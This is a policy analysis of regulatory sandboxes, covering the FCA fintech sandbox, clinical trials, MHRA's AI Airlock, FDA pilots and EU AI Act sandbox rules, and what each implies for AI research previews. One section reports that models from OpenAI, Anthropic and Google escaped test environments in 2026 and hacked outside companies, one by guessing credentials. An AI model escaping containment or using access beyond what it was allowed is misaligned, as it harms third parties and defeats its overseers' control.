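The FCA decides whether to lift the restrictions on a firm's licence by applying the standards it would apply to any financial firm, not by checking whether the firm hit the targets in its testing plan. Deloitte found that firms were largely free to choose their own measures of success, which usually tracked commercial goals such as customer sign-ups. The sandbox therefore needs no pass mark of its own, because a regulator has already defined an acceptable insurance agent or payments company. A sandbox for general-purpose AI models would have no such standard unless lawmakers wrote one.

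Even with a standard in place, the participants Deloitte interviewed called the exit the least clear stage. Most firms received an official exit date, but a few had no clear "graduation day". One blockchain start-up was still dealing with its sandbox case officer after submitting its final report, because the FCA had not yet moved it to the ordinary supervisors. Such problems were more common in the early cohorts and among firms whose legal position was unclear, which sandboxes are supposed to help.

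The process is slow by software standards. On the FCA's current timetable, a firm waits 10 to 15 weeks for a decision and spends about four weeks preparing. After it receives a licence, it may take up to three months to start testing, then tests for six months and may take up to three more to report. This takes roughly nine to sixteen months in total, not counting the time the FCA needs to grant the restricted licence or lift its restrictions. Some firms told Deloitte's interviewers that they wanted the testing period to start only once they had their licence.

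Laka finished its test in 2018, extended its partnership with Zurich and obtained an unrestricted licence. By 2019 it was selling its insurance on a larger scale.

### Ten years of applications

In its first year the sandbox received 146 applications across two cohorts. The FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those had tested or were testing by October 2017. The other nine never started, in some cases because they could not reach an agreement with a partner. Three quarters of the firms in the first cohort completed their tests, and around 90% of those continued towards a wider launch.

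The first cohort had 24 firms, so these percentages mean that about 18 finished and 16 continued. They leave out the firms that dropped out before finishing. About two thirds of all the firms admitted were moving towards a launch.

The FCA has since given fuller figures in a reply to a freedom-of-information request, *FOI2026/00771* (2026). It counts 55 acceptances in the first two cohorts instead of 50 and does not explain the difference.

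| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts 1 and 2 (2016–17) | 146 | 55 | 38% |
| Cohorts 3 to 7 (2017–21) | 355 | 111 | 31% |
| After cohort 7, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The sharp fall in acceptances after 2021 coincided with a change in procedure. In August 2021, the FCA stopped admitting firms in cohorts and opened the scheme all year round, as *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox* (McKee and Troullinou, 2022) describes. The recent figures probably understate acceptances, because the FCA publishes firms' names only when they begin testing, and some applications were still awaiting a decision when it compiled the numbers. Even so, the scheme accepted far fewer firms in its second five years than the 166 it accepted in its first five.

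Demand has recovered, largely in fields where the law is about to change. In 2025 the sandbox and the FCA's advice service together received 194 applications, 49% more than in 2024, and 31% of them involved AI. The AI products the FCA describes have a stated purpose. Count Finance, for example, tested an app that gives fully automated savings and investment advice, and Bourn AI tested a generative AI tool that helps assess small businesses for credit.

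The FCA now plans to test more firms in groups again, so that it can compare evidence from firms trying similar products at the same time. In February 2026 it chose four of 20 applicants to test stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the pound. Payment Expert (2026) reports that the four include the fintech company Revolut, and that the results will help shape crypto rules due in October 2027. The FCA set a deadline of 30 November 2026 for applications to another group, on climate scenarios, and expects that group's tests to start in early 2027 and last six months on average.

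The stablecoin group's test ends differently from Laka's. Laka entered a market with settled rules and had to show that it could meet them. The stablecoin firms are testing while the regulator is still writing the rules, and their licences will have to fit whatever it decides. Their situation is closer to that of an AI developer today, but it also gives them a chance to influence the standard they will later have to meet.

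### Entry without individual approval

Australia lets many firms into its sandbox without selecting them individually. In December 2016 its financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, exempted small tests of certain products from licensing. A firm had to notify the regulator and could test for up to 12 months with no more than 100 retail clients. For products such as deposits and listed shares, each retail client could put in up to A$10,000, and total client exposure could not exceed A$5 million. The firm also had to belong to a dispute-resolution scheme and have a way to pay compensation.

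For a firm selling only those products, the retail side of a test could put at most A$1 million at risk, and the regulator knew this without reading a testing plan. A revised exemption in 2020 lengthened the maximum test to 24 months, covered more products, and required that a product be new and likely to benefit the public on balance. The regulator has 30 days to check a notification, and the test can go ahead unless the regulator objects.

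Automatic entry is quicker and more predictable, and officials don't have to choose among firms. But they learn less about each firm than a British case officer would, and they cannot adjust the safeguards to an unusual product the way the FCA did with the house-sale guarantee. The main difficulty is that the limits must be safe for every firm that might use them. Australian officials could write such limits because they knew the products and could measure the danger in dollars. Nobody has yet found a comparable unit for the danger of a general-purpose AI model, so a research preview would probably need case-by-case review like Britain's, at least at first.

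### What the studies measured

Most research on the British sandbox concerns the money that participants raised. In a 2020 Bank for International Settlements study that Allen discusses, Giulio Cornelli and three co-authors found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering than comparable firms did. Participants were also 50% more likely to raise any capital, so a firm with a 10% chance of raising money in a given period would instead have a 15% chance. They survived at higher rates and patented more.

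Comparing participants with all other start-ups would mislead, because the FCA picks firms that look ready and original. Cornelli and co-authors instead compared cohorts that the FCA admitted at different times. A firm that entered in July 2016 and one that entered in July 2018 had both passed the FCA's screening, but only the first had been in the sandbox in 2017. If the two had been raising money at a similar rate before the first entered, and the first then raised more, the sandbox is a plausible cause. Cornelli and co-authors also matched participants with similar firms that never entered, and found much the same.

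The method cannot remove every difference between early and late entrants. The FCA admits firms that are ready to test, and such firms may be about to look for investors anyway. The sample is also small, as the FCA had accepted only 153 firms in six cohorts by the time the study came out. Investors may also have moved some funds from rejected applicants to accepted ones. If so, the study would show a gain for participants even if total investment had not grown.

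In a 2022 paper, Thomas Hellmann, Alexander Montag and Nir Vulkan found gains for other fintech start-ups but no added momentum for sandbox participants. They also found signs that the FCA had admitted firms that were already stronger than the rest.

The sandbox could help start-ups outside it through public guidance. The FCA had accepted 135 propositions by 2019, 52 of which used distributed ledgers, and it drew on that work when it wrote public guidance on which crypto activities need a licence. But sandbox firms also cluster in fields that were already growing, such as payments, so the sandbox may not have caused an increase in start-ups in those fields.

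The two studies are hard to reconcile on whether participants gained. If the FCA mostly admitted firms that would have done well anyway, Cornelli and co-authors' estimate is too high. If the sandbox also helped firms outside it, the comparison firms in their study benefited, and the estimate could be too low. Both could be true, and there are too few firms to separate the effects with any confidence. A benefit to the wider industry would be the better argument for public money, since the participants' investors could pay for a benefit that went only to participants.

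The FCA's own comparisons are simpler and weaker. In 2019 it reported that 76% of the first cohort's firms were still active about two years later, compared with 57% of the firms it had rejected. It had already checked that the accepted firms had the resources to run a test, so they would probably have lasted longer anyway. It also reported that six start-ups from the first cohort had raised over £135 million in total, but one or two large deals could account for most of that. The FCA cautions that it cannot know how these firms would have done without its help.

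Licence applications from insurance intermediaries and payments firms in the sandbox took about 60% of the usual time, not counting the weeks of support they received before applying. In 2021, an outside count by the news site AltFi found that 22% of the fintechs that had taken part had gone out of business (Chatenay, 2021, *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed*). That is not a bad record for start-ups, but survival doesn't show how a firm treated its customers.

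None of these studies measured harm to customers. Neither Cornelli and co-authors nor Hellmann and colleagues examined how many customers lost money, bought something unsuitable or complained. The FCA reported in 2017 that every test kept to the standard safeguards, but gave no count of complaints or compensation. In 2019 it wrote that it could not isolate the sandbox's effect on prices, access or convenience.

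Some individual tests measured benefits well. The bank HSBC and the start-up Pariti tested an app that helped customers save automatically, in a trial that the FCA's behavioural economists helped design. Customers using the automatic rules saved about 20% more than similar people outside the trial. A study of harm could use the same design, comparing complaints and losses among a sandbox firm's customers with those of similar customers elsewhere. It would need many more customers than most tests have, because serious losses are much rarer than small changes in saving.

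In 2019 the FCA committed to collecting more information on the firms it supports and following them for longer, so that it could compare them with similar firms outside the scheme. It later described the sandbox's results in its *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective report*, again citing the 50% and 15% increases in fundraising.

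## How health regulators supervise tests of unproven products

Health regulators were supervising clinical trials, which are limited tests of unproven products, decades before the FCA opened its sandbox. Newer health sandboxes keep some of the protections of clinical trials and drop others.

### The clinical trial

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials before a regulator decides whether to approve it. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to roughly 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients who have the disease, to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients, usually assigned at random. After approval, researchers run phase 4 studies to look for problems that the earlier trials were too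 small to find.

Drug trials start small so that a very dangerous drug harms few people, and they grow because small trials, like small sandbox tests, miss rare harms. With 3,000 patients, researchers have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000.

An ethics committee, which American law calls an institutional review board, must approve the plan for a drug trial before anyone enrols. The plan specifies which patients may join and the primary endpoint, the result used to judge whether the drug worked. Researchers must explain the purpose, risks and alternatives to each participant and get their informed consent. Participants can leave at any time.

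It also sets rules for stopping. A common phase 1 design for cancer drugs treats three patients at a time. If none has a severe reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if none of those three has a severe reaction. In every other case they stop raising the dose. Suppose a dose causes severe reactions in half the people who take it. The chance that the researchers go on to a higher dose is 0.5³ + (3 × 0.5³) × 0.5³, or about 17%. For a dose that causes them in one person in ten, the chance is about 91%.

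In many large trials, an independent committee of clinicians and statisticians checks the results at agreed intervals, while the treating doctors do not know who is getting the drug. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of showing a false effect, but five checks as the data accumulate raise that to about 14%. Statisticians therefore require stronger evidence to stop a trial early. Under the widely used O'Brien–Fleming rule with five checks, the gap between the groups must reach 4.56 standard errors at the first check but only 2.04 at the last, compared with 1.96 for a single test.

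In December 2006, Pfizer's trial of the heart drug torcetrapib, with about 15,000 patients, ended early. The drug raised "good" cholesterol by about 70%, as Pfizer had hoped, but the monitoring committee counted 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 among the others. The difference crossed a limit set in advance, and Pfizer abandoned the drug.

Many medical devices reach patients on far less evidence than a clinical trial provides. In the United States, a manufacturer can often get clearance by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,300 AI devices, and TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) describes a study that found patient-outcome evaluations for only three of them. A health sandbox can therefore be much less rigorous than a clinical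 trial and still improve on ordinary practice.

### How the AI Airlock works

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened the AI Airlock in spring 2024 for AI products that count as medical devices because their makers intend them for a medical purpose. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) records 40 applications. The agency accepted five products, four of which completed the pilot. For the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to May 2026, it received 51 applications in three weeks and chose seven products, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). About three quarters of those applications came from firms with few employees.

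The MHRA drew up a longlist using published criteria and interviewed the longlisted applicants, and a clinician-led board confirmed the choice. The agency wanted a group of products that raised related questions, so selection depended partly on the regulatory problem a product posed. The problems in the second phase were how to keep a product within its intended purpose, how to measure AI that analyses laboratory samples, and how to manage changes after approval. Joining was free, but the MHRA told pilot applicants to pay for their own tests and expect to finish within six months.

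The names of the test settings can be misleading. A "simulation" is a workshop where regulators, doctors, engineers and patients discuss scenarios involving the product. In a "virtual" test, the firm runs the product on a computer with controlled data. In the pilot, "real-world" testing meant running the product in a hospital alongside doctors, on anonymised patient data, without using its output in decisions about patients. The second phase used retrospective or synthetic data for its real-world tests, which were not clinical investigations, according to the report. Four of the seven products were tested only in the workshops.

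The Airlock had little need for the stopping rules used in clinical trials because no patient's treatment depended on a product under test. For the same reason, it cannot show whether patients fare better with a product than without it. Before a preview, an AI developer can do something similar by running a new model on stored requests and comparing its answers with the old model's, without anyone relying on the new answers.

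The Airlock produces reports and recommendations but does not approve products for sale. In Britain, independent organisations called Approved Bodies assess most devices above the lowest risk class, and a firm in the Airlock still has to satisfy them. In a blog post, the MHRA (2025) describes the Airlock's results as only a snapshot of the firms' continuing work to validate their products.

### Invented facts

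Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state things that are false or that their sources do not support. The pilot tested a remedy with SmartGuideline, AutoMedica's tool for answering medical questions. The tool retrieves relevant passages from the clinical guidelines of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and the model bases its answer on them. Across 436 medical questions, a baseline model made something up 23 times, while SmartGuideline never did.

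Finding no invented answers in 436 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, or one in 145. At that rate, a busy service would soon produce errors. The MHRA warns that such errors may be rare in tests before launch, and wants firms and clinicians to report them after launch. The experiment also provides no evidence about questions that NICE's guidelines do not cover.

The pilot also cast doubt on the common practice of using one model to grade another's output. Philips, the health technology company, used a language model to generate 4,000 synthetic radiology reports, then assessed them with human and automated reviewers. The MHRA worried that a model grading another model's output could reinforce errors they share instead of catching them. In the second phase, a team from NHS England tested a tool that summarises patients' records when they leave hospital. The team concluded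 that automated scores help with monitoring but cannot replace checks by clinicians.

### Drifting beyond the intended purpose

A medical device's intended purpose determines its risk class and the evidence its maker must supply. Language models make that purpose hard to enforce. TORTUS, one of the second-phase products, listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. If it adds a diagnosis that the doctor never made, it goes beyond note-taking. The MHRA found signs of output beyond the intended purpose in about 39% of real-world notes without active safeguards, and in 20% with them.

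One of the safeguards, which removed invented content, worked in both virtual and real-world tests. Another, which blocked attempts to manipulate the model with hidden or hostile instructions, greatly reduced drift in virtual tests but had no significant effect in real-world ones, because the doctors were not trying to manipulate the model. A test's results therefore depend heavily on who takes part, and an open preview of a chatbot would probably need the second safeguard, since some of its users will try to break it.

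A product can also gradually become a medical device as features are added. Numan, which sells weight-loss care online, brought an AI system that chats with customers and monitors them. Workshop participants were comfortable with general advice on diet and exercise. They began to see the product as a medical device once it explained a customer's own blood results, remembered symptoms over time and worked alongside clinicians, though no single feature had changed its status. They also gave labels and disclaimers much less weight when looking at concrete examples than when discussing the question in the abstract.

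### Human checks that weaken

The FCA relied on human advisers to check automated financial advice. The Airlock's findings suggest that such checks can weaken over time. TORTUS was nearly always right in real-world testing, with a precision of 0.989, and workshop participants expected doctors to read its notes less carefully as they came to trust it. In the pilot, the company Newton's Tree monitored the use of an AI tool on 180 reports at two hospitals and found that staff at one relied on it too much. Fatigue, time pressure, distraction and experience all contributed.

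This is thin evidence of how fast attention fades, since it comes from one hospital and the opinions of workshop participants. The MHRA suggests watching for indirect signs, such as how long doctors spend reviewing a note and how much they edit it. Some clinicians pointed out that they could not guarantee 99% accuracy in their own notes, so a fair test would compare the tool with current practice.

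### Changes after approval

Second-phase firms told the MHRA that models supplied by other companies can change a product's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace to a particular update. For example, after a hospital approves a summarising tool, a new version of the underlying model could change the tool's summaries even if the tool's maker has not changed its own code.

The MHRA is interested in predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer agrees beforehand which changes it may make and what evidence each one needs. The NHS England team drafted one for its summarising tool, covering changes to prompts, reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring itself. Each change has a trigger, a set of checks and a person who must approve it. The tool's monitoring already tracks invented content, completeness and how well summaries match the records. Under the plan, a change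 that fails thresholds on these measures is blocked, much as a stopping rule halts a trial.

It is hard to decide which changes matter. Replacing the model with another from the same family might be minor, while switching to one that reasons differently might be major. DeepX Health, which makes a skin cancer tool, explored removing the step where a clinician confirms the result. This would leave the model unchanged but could change the risk considerably. British law had no formal provision for plans for such changes during the tests. Draft regulations published in 2026 would add one, but only for products that an Approved Body assesses, which leaves out the lowest-risk class.

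An outside research agency, Woodnewton, evaluated the second phase. Participants liked the programme and its staff but wanted it to produce clearer guidance, and technical experts thought tests should last 6 to 12 months. As with the fintech studies, the evaluation did not measure what happened to patients, which would have been difficult because the tests involved no live patients. The government has since given the Airlock £3.6 million over three years.

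### Mental health chatbots

On 23 November 2026, the MHRA and NICE opened applications for a separate Airlock for mental health products, part of a programme that the Wellcome charity funds. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. It notes that some of these chatbots may count as medical devices while others may not.

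A general assistant offered without medical claims may fall outside device law, even if thousands of people use it as a therapist. The Numan workshop points towards judging a product by what it does and how people use it. If regulators took that approach to general assistants, they would have to decide how much medical use makes one a medical product. The new Airlock has no results yet.

### Singapore's telemedicine sandbox

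In April 2018, Singapore's Ministry of Health opened a sandbox called the Licensing Experimentation and Adaptation Programme, starting with telemedicine. Singapore licensed clinics by their premises, which suited in-person care much better than video consultations. The ministry let selected providers operate while it studied the risks and worked out appropriate rules.

Parliament passed the Healthcare Services Act in January 2020. The Act licenses services instead of premises, and since June 2023 clinics have needed a licence that covers remote care. The ministry consulted on a draft in early 2018, before the sandbox opened, so the sandbox probably did more to help settle the details of telemedicine rules than to prompt the law.

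The ministry could punish a clinic by revoking its licence. In late 2024 it did this to MaNaDr, a telemedicine clinic, after finding more than 100,000 consultations in one month that lasted a minute or less. Officials could easily recognise the failure because they already knew what a proper consultation involves.

### Vetting firms instead of products

The FDA began its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot in 2017. Like change control plans, it was a response to software changing too often for officials to review every version. The FDA proposed to assess the company instead, on criteria such as patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity. A company that passed could sell lower-risk software after a lighter review, or none, and would share data on how the software performed. More than 100 companies applied, and the agency picked nine, including Apple, Samsung and Roche.

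In 2018, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith asked what legal authority the FDA had for the pilot. American law requires the FDA to judge devices, so it could not clear a product just because it trusted the manufacturer. It therefore ran its tests within existing procedures, comparing the new approach with ordinary reviews. In September 2022, it closed the pilot with a report that found the approach impractical under its current powers, which only Congress could change.

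Even with legal authority, a regulator that vetted AI developers would learn only that a firm works carefully, although the approach is appealing because a company may update a model every few weeks. Pfizer was an experienced company running a well-designed trial, but more people still died on its drug, and the trial protected later patients because somebody counted those deaths.

### TEMPO and its limits

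The FDA's current pilot avoids Pre-Cert's legal problem because the agency only promises not to enforce certain rules and does not create a new route to market. Utah does the same for health AI pilots under state law. FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025) links the pilot to ACCESS, an experiment in which Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, pays for chronic care according to measurable results.

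The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas: early signs of heart, kidney or metabolic disease; established disease of those kinds; chronic muscle and joint pain; and depression or anxiety. That makes up to about 40 in total, although the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) gives the overall limit as ten. The firm also complains that the FDA has not explained the benefits of joining in any detail. Only manufacturers in the United States qualify, so that officials can inspect them and their records.

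A device must support clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and must not have the potential to cause serious harm. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, a company that offers its device outside ACCESS is also outside the pilot and must follow the ordinary rules. The published terms cap the number of companies but not the number of patients, which they limit indirectly through diagnosis, supervision and a payment scheme. Medicare's payment records should make compliance with these limits easier to check than compliance with a promise in a chatbot's terms of use.

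The FDA may leave some rules unenforced, including those on authorisation before sale, informed consent and ethics review. The last two are the core protections of a clinical trial. *Access Unlocked Part 2*, by the consulting firm Manatt, reports that care providers who use a TEMPO device must get enhanced consent from patients, which would restore some of the protection through the payment scheme.

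Applicants propose performance goals, a statistical plan and a timetable, and report adverse events at intervals, such as every six months. The FDA expects them to use the data to apply for authorisation, but warns that taking part does not indicate whether it will authorise the product. The notice does not require an independent monitoring committee. It sets no common end date or stopping rule, so these depend on what each company agrees with the agency.

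The FDA (2026) announced the pilot's first participant, Dexcom, on 22 July. Dexcom's product combines glucose readings with AI-generated insights for people at risk of type 2 diabetes. Three more companies had joined by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. One is SonderMind, whose app is for adults with moderate depression or anxiety who are also in therapy or taking medication.

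The FDA also selected Limbic for its pilot. Limbic's AI voice agent gives Medicare patients 20-minute phone sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, with clinician oversight, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*. MedTech Dive calls Limbic a London company, so the FDA has presumably accepted its American operation as the manufacturer.

Limbic's place is hard to reconcile with the rule against devices that could cause serious harm. At an FDA meeting on generative AI for mental health, an agency speaker listed missed crises as a hazard. A clinician who follows the patient might notice what the voice agent misses, but the Airlock's findings on fading attention are a reason to check whether that happens. MedTech Dive reports that patient groups have called for broader oversight. The FDA is still working out its general approach. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI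 regulations* (Reuter, 2026) describes a discussion paper the agency published in August on the technology's "unique risks".

### One indication and one endpoint

Refunds protect fintech customers but cannot undo a death, so medicine relies more on patients' consent beforehand. People with no stake in the product also decide whether a clinical trial continues, whereas the FCA's case officer works closely with the firm. Many fintech firms counted sign-ups, but a clinical trial has to show a benefit, so a drug that patients like still fails if it does not work.

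Developers could adopt consent and independent monitoring for research previews of AI models by telling users plainly that they are taking part in a test, and by letting outside experts see incident reports and recommend a halt. Consent would not cover people whom users harm, and the experts would need access to data that developers usually keep private.

Evidence of benefit is much harder to copy, because a trial needs an indication, meaning the condition and patients a treatment is for. Researchers use the indication to decide whom to enrol, what to compare the treatment with and how many people they need. For example, a standard calculation gives about 3,200 patients in each group for a trial of a diagnostic tool that might cut missed diagnoses from 10% to 8%. Researchers can't do this calculation for a general-purpose model until they have picked a use.

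Testing many uses at once does not solve the problem. If researchers compared a new model with an old one on 100 tasks, each at the 5% significance threshold, they would expect to find about five apparent differences even if the models were equally good. Requiring stronger evidence on each task would take many more users. Researchers would also have to decide whether better legal drafting makes up for worse medical advice. Torcetrapib's monitoring committee could act because it could compare total deaths, counting each death equally.

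Even a product with a single purpose may lack a clear endpoint. Octopath, a second-phase Airlock product that examines tissue samples for cancer, detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists. Chemical staining suggested that many of the extra detections were real, so the pathologists' counts were no longer a reliable standard for judging the product. Its makers also reported a sensitivity of about 91%, which varied noticeably from week to week as the mix of patients changed.

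Researchers can still run a proper trial of a model for one use at a time. They could randomly assign depressed patients to Limbic's phone sessions or to usual care, and compare their symptoms after three months. A good result would support using that product for those patients, but the underlying model's other uses would remain untested.

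## What AI sandbox laws cover and leave out

Most AI developers need no licence, so lawmakers must offer them something other than permission to trade to attract them to a sandbox. The EU offers guidance and protection from fines, a bill in the US Senate would offer waivers of federal rules, and Utah already relaxes some state law for particular companies. A research preview could enter some of these schemes as a product built on a model. Its developer would usually gain less than a fintech start-up does, because few of the rules that a sandbox can relax would hinder a preview.

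### Getting a preview into an EU sandbox

The AI Act opens sandboxes to providers of AI systems, as *Article 58* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out. Suppose a start-up in Lyon trains a general-purpose model, builds an assistant on it that reads a user's email and carries out tasks, and wants 2,000 people to try the assistant as a research preview. The start-up could apply to a sandbox with the assistant but not with the model alone.

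The assistant must also be innovative. The European Commission adopted detailed sandbox rules, Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen*, a Norwegian page on the regulation, reproduces its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles. Under the recitals, a project can be innovative through its technology, a new use of existing technology, or better safeguards, so the assistant would probably meet this requirement. Authorities may also consider how mature the project is, what they would learn from it, and whether it serves the public interest.

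Timing is a bigger obstacle, because a sandbox is for developing and testing systems before a provider places them on the market, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. A company that has already opened a free preview to the European public is probably too late to enter one. The Commission's draft of the detailed rules also allowed in systems undergoing significant modification, according to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* (2025).

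The start-up would wait up to three months for a decision. It could appeal against a refusal, which applicants to the FCA cannot do. It would get priority over large companies and normally pay nothing, while a large developer could be charged the actual cost of the service.

The AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose AI, may now set up its own sandbox. It would cover the systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75, including those where one company makes both the model and the product built on it, such as ChatGPT, Claude and the Lyon assistant. Of the EU schemes, this one best matches a research preview, but the law does not require the AI Office to create it, and smaller firms would again have priority.

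### What the developer would gain

If the start-up keeps to the plan it agreed with the authority and follows the official advice in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaching the AI Act. This protection covers another law, such as data-protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law took an active part and gave guidance.

The value of this protection depends on the size of the company. For most breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small firms. A start-up with a turnover of €4 million therefore risks at most €120,000, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks up to €600 million. Large developers would gain most from the protection, but they have the lowest priority for sandbox places.

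The start-up remains liable for any damage its test does to other people. If the assistant forwards a client's confidential contract to a competitor, the client can sue, even if an official approved the plan. The authority must make sure the start-up deals adequately with any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If nothing would reduce the risk enough, the authority can suspend the test, temporarily or permanently, and must tell the AI Office if it does.

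The authority must write the exit report and, if asked, certify which activities the start-up completed successfully. Leaving the sandbox gives the product neither approval nor a presumption of conformity, under which a regulator assumes that a product meets the rules unless someone shows otherwise. Other authorities must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent.

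That assessment applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. A general email assistant is not normally high-risk, so the start-up has no assessment to speed up. FARI (2025), a Brussels institute for AI research, raised the underlying question before the EU had settled its detailed rules. The Act opens sandboxes to any provider that meets the criteria, but one of their main aims is to help with compliance, which matters most to firms with many obligations.

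Other developers may also learn little from the exit report, because an authority can publish it only if the company agrees. However, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur says on its *AI regulatory sandboxes* page that all AI innovators will have access to lessons from the sandboxes. Authorities must also publish annual reports, or summaries of them, covering results and incidents, so outsiders should at least learn how a scheme is doing overall.

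### Testing on real people

Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows companies to test certain high-risk systems on real people without joining a sandbox, under conditions similar to those of a clinical trial. The company submits a plan to the national authority, and the plan can count as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions.

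The 2026 amendment extended this kind of testing to more products, and Digital Policy Alert dates the change to 2 August 2026. Most research previews still fall outside Article 60, because it covers only high-risk systems. They would also struggle to meet the last condition, because some of their effects can't be reversed. A company can have a person reconsider a rejected loan application, but nobody can undo the effect of a fraudulent email that a stranger has already read and believed.

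In a sandbox, the Lyon start-up could let 2,000 people use its assistant before the legal date of release, an advantage that Article 60 does not offer it. Under the Act's definitions, testing a system in real-world conditions does not count as placing it on the market if the test meets the rules for sandboxes or those of Article 60. An ordinary preview would probably bring the release date forward. No authority or court appears to have settled whether the model inside the assistant would also count as unreleased. If it would, the start-up could put off the Act's separate duties for model developers.

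### Duties that come with the model

Since August 2025, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document how it works, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses "systemic risk".

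The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level the leading models passed some time ago. Developers of such models must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission enforces these rules itself and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. A national authority running a sandbox could promise a developer little about its model, because it does not enforce this part of the law.

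The duties begin when the developer places the model on the market, and calling the release "research" makes little difference. Article 2 exempts models developed and used for the sole purpose of scientific research, but a company that collects feedback for its next commercial product also has a commercial purpose. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model as placed on the market if a company offers it through an API, a download or a chatbot, among other routes. Access doesn't have to be open to everyone, so a preview for 50 European banks would probably count, provided the company supplies the model in the course of its business.

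Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover some models that never leave the company. According to the Act's recitals, a developer that uses its own model internally should be treated as having placed it on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. This could include a company that runs its customer support on an unreleased model.

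### The research exemption and the escaped agents

Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exemption became controversial in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic said its models had hacked three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies. The model had guessed credentials, which it treated as permitted by the test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

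Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's AI Office began looking into the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and that some lawyers argue the office has no power to act. On their reading, the companies were testing models before release, which Article 2 of the AI Act exempts. Ordinary computer-crime and liability law would still apply.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Hugging Face is part of the real world, but the companies can reply that they intended the agents to stay inside the laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects that reading. He told MLex (2026) that the Act does not create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled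 environment and starts to operate outside it.

Uuk has the better argument about the exemption's purpose. Lawmakers can safely exempt laboratory work when its effects stay in the laboratory, and here the effects went beyond it. However, the companies have a reasonable argument from the wording, and courts are often reluctant to fine someone under a rule that did not clearly apply. The case may also depend on facts that are not yet public, such as whether the agents ran on models that were already on sale in another version.

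According to Faisal's summary of a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, the AI Office could open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip into January.

None of these incidents involved a research preview. Outsiders were harmed even though the models had no outside users. A company normally enters an AI sandbox when it wants people to try its product, which is too late to catch accidents like these. Under current law, officials could closely supervise the Lyon start-up while it tests an email assistant on 2,000 volunteers, but they would have no say over a much larger company's hacking tests unless Uuk's reading prevails.

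### Sandboxes that have yet to open

EU countries have been slow to set up their sandboxes. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament briefing by Marcelin, cites Ahern's count from August 2025, when only Spain had one running. Five countries were setting theirs up, four had said they would, and 16 had announced nothing. Spain's sandbox started with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority used the experience to publish compliance guidelines in December 2025. It seems to be working as intended as a guidance sandbox for products with a stated purpose.

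Marcelin also warns that countries will give their authorities unequal resources, and that companies may then pick the least demanding sandbox. The adopted rules address this with common selection criteria and mutual recognition of results. But mutual recognition could also make the problem worse, because a lenient authority's exit report would carry the same legal weight across the EU.

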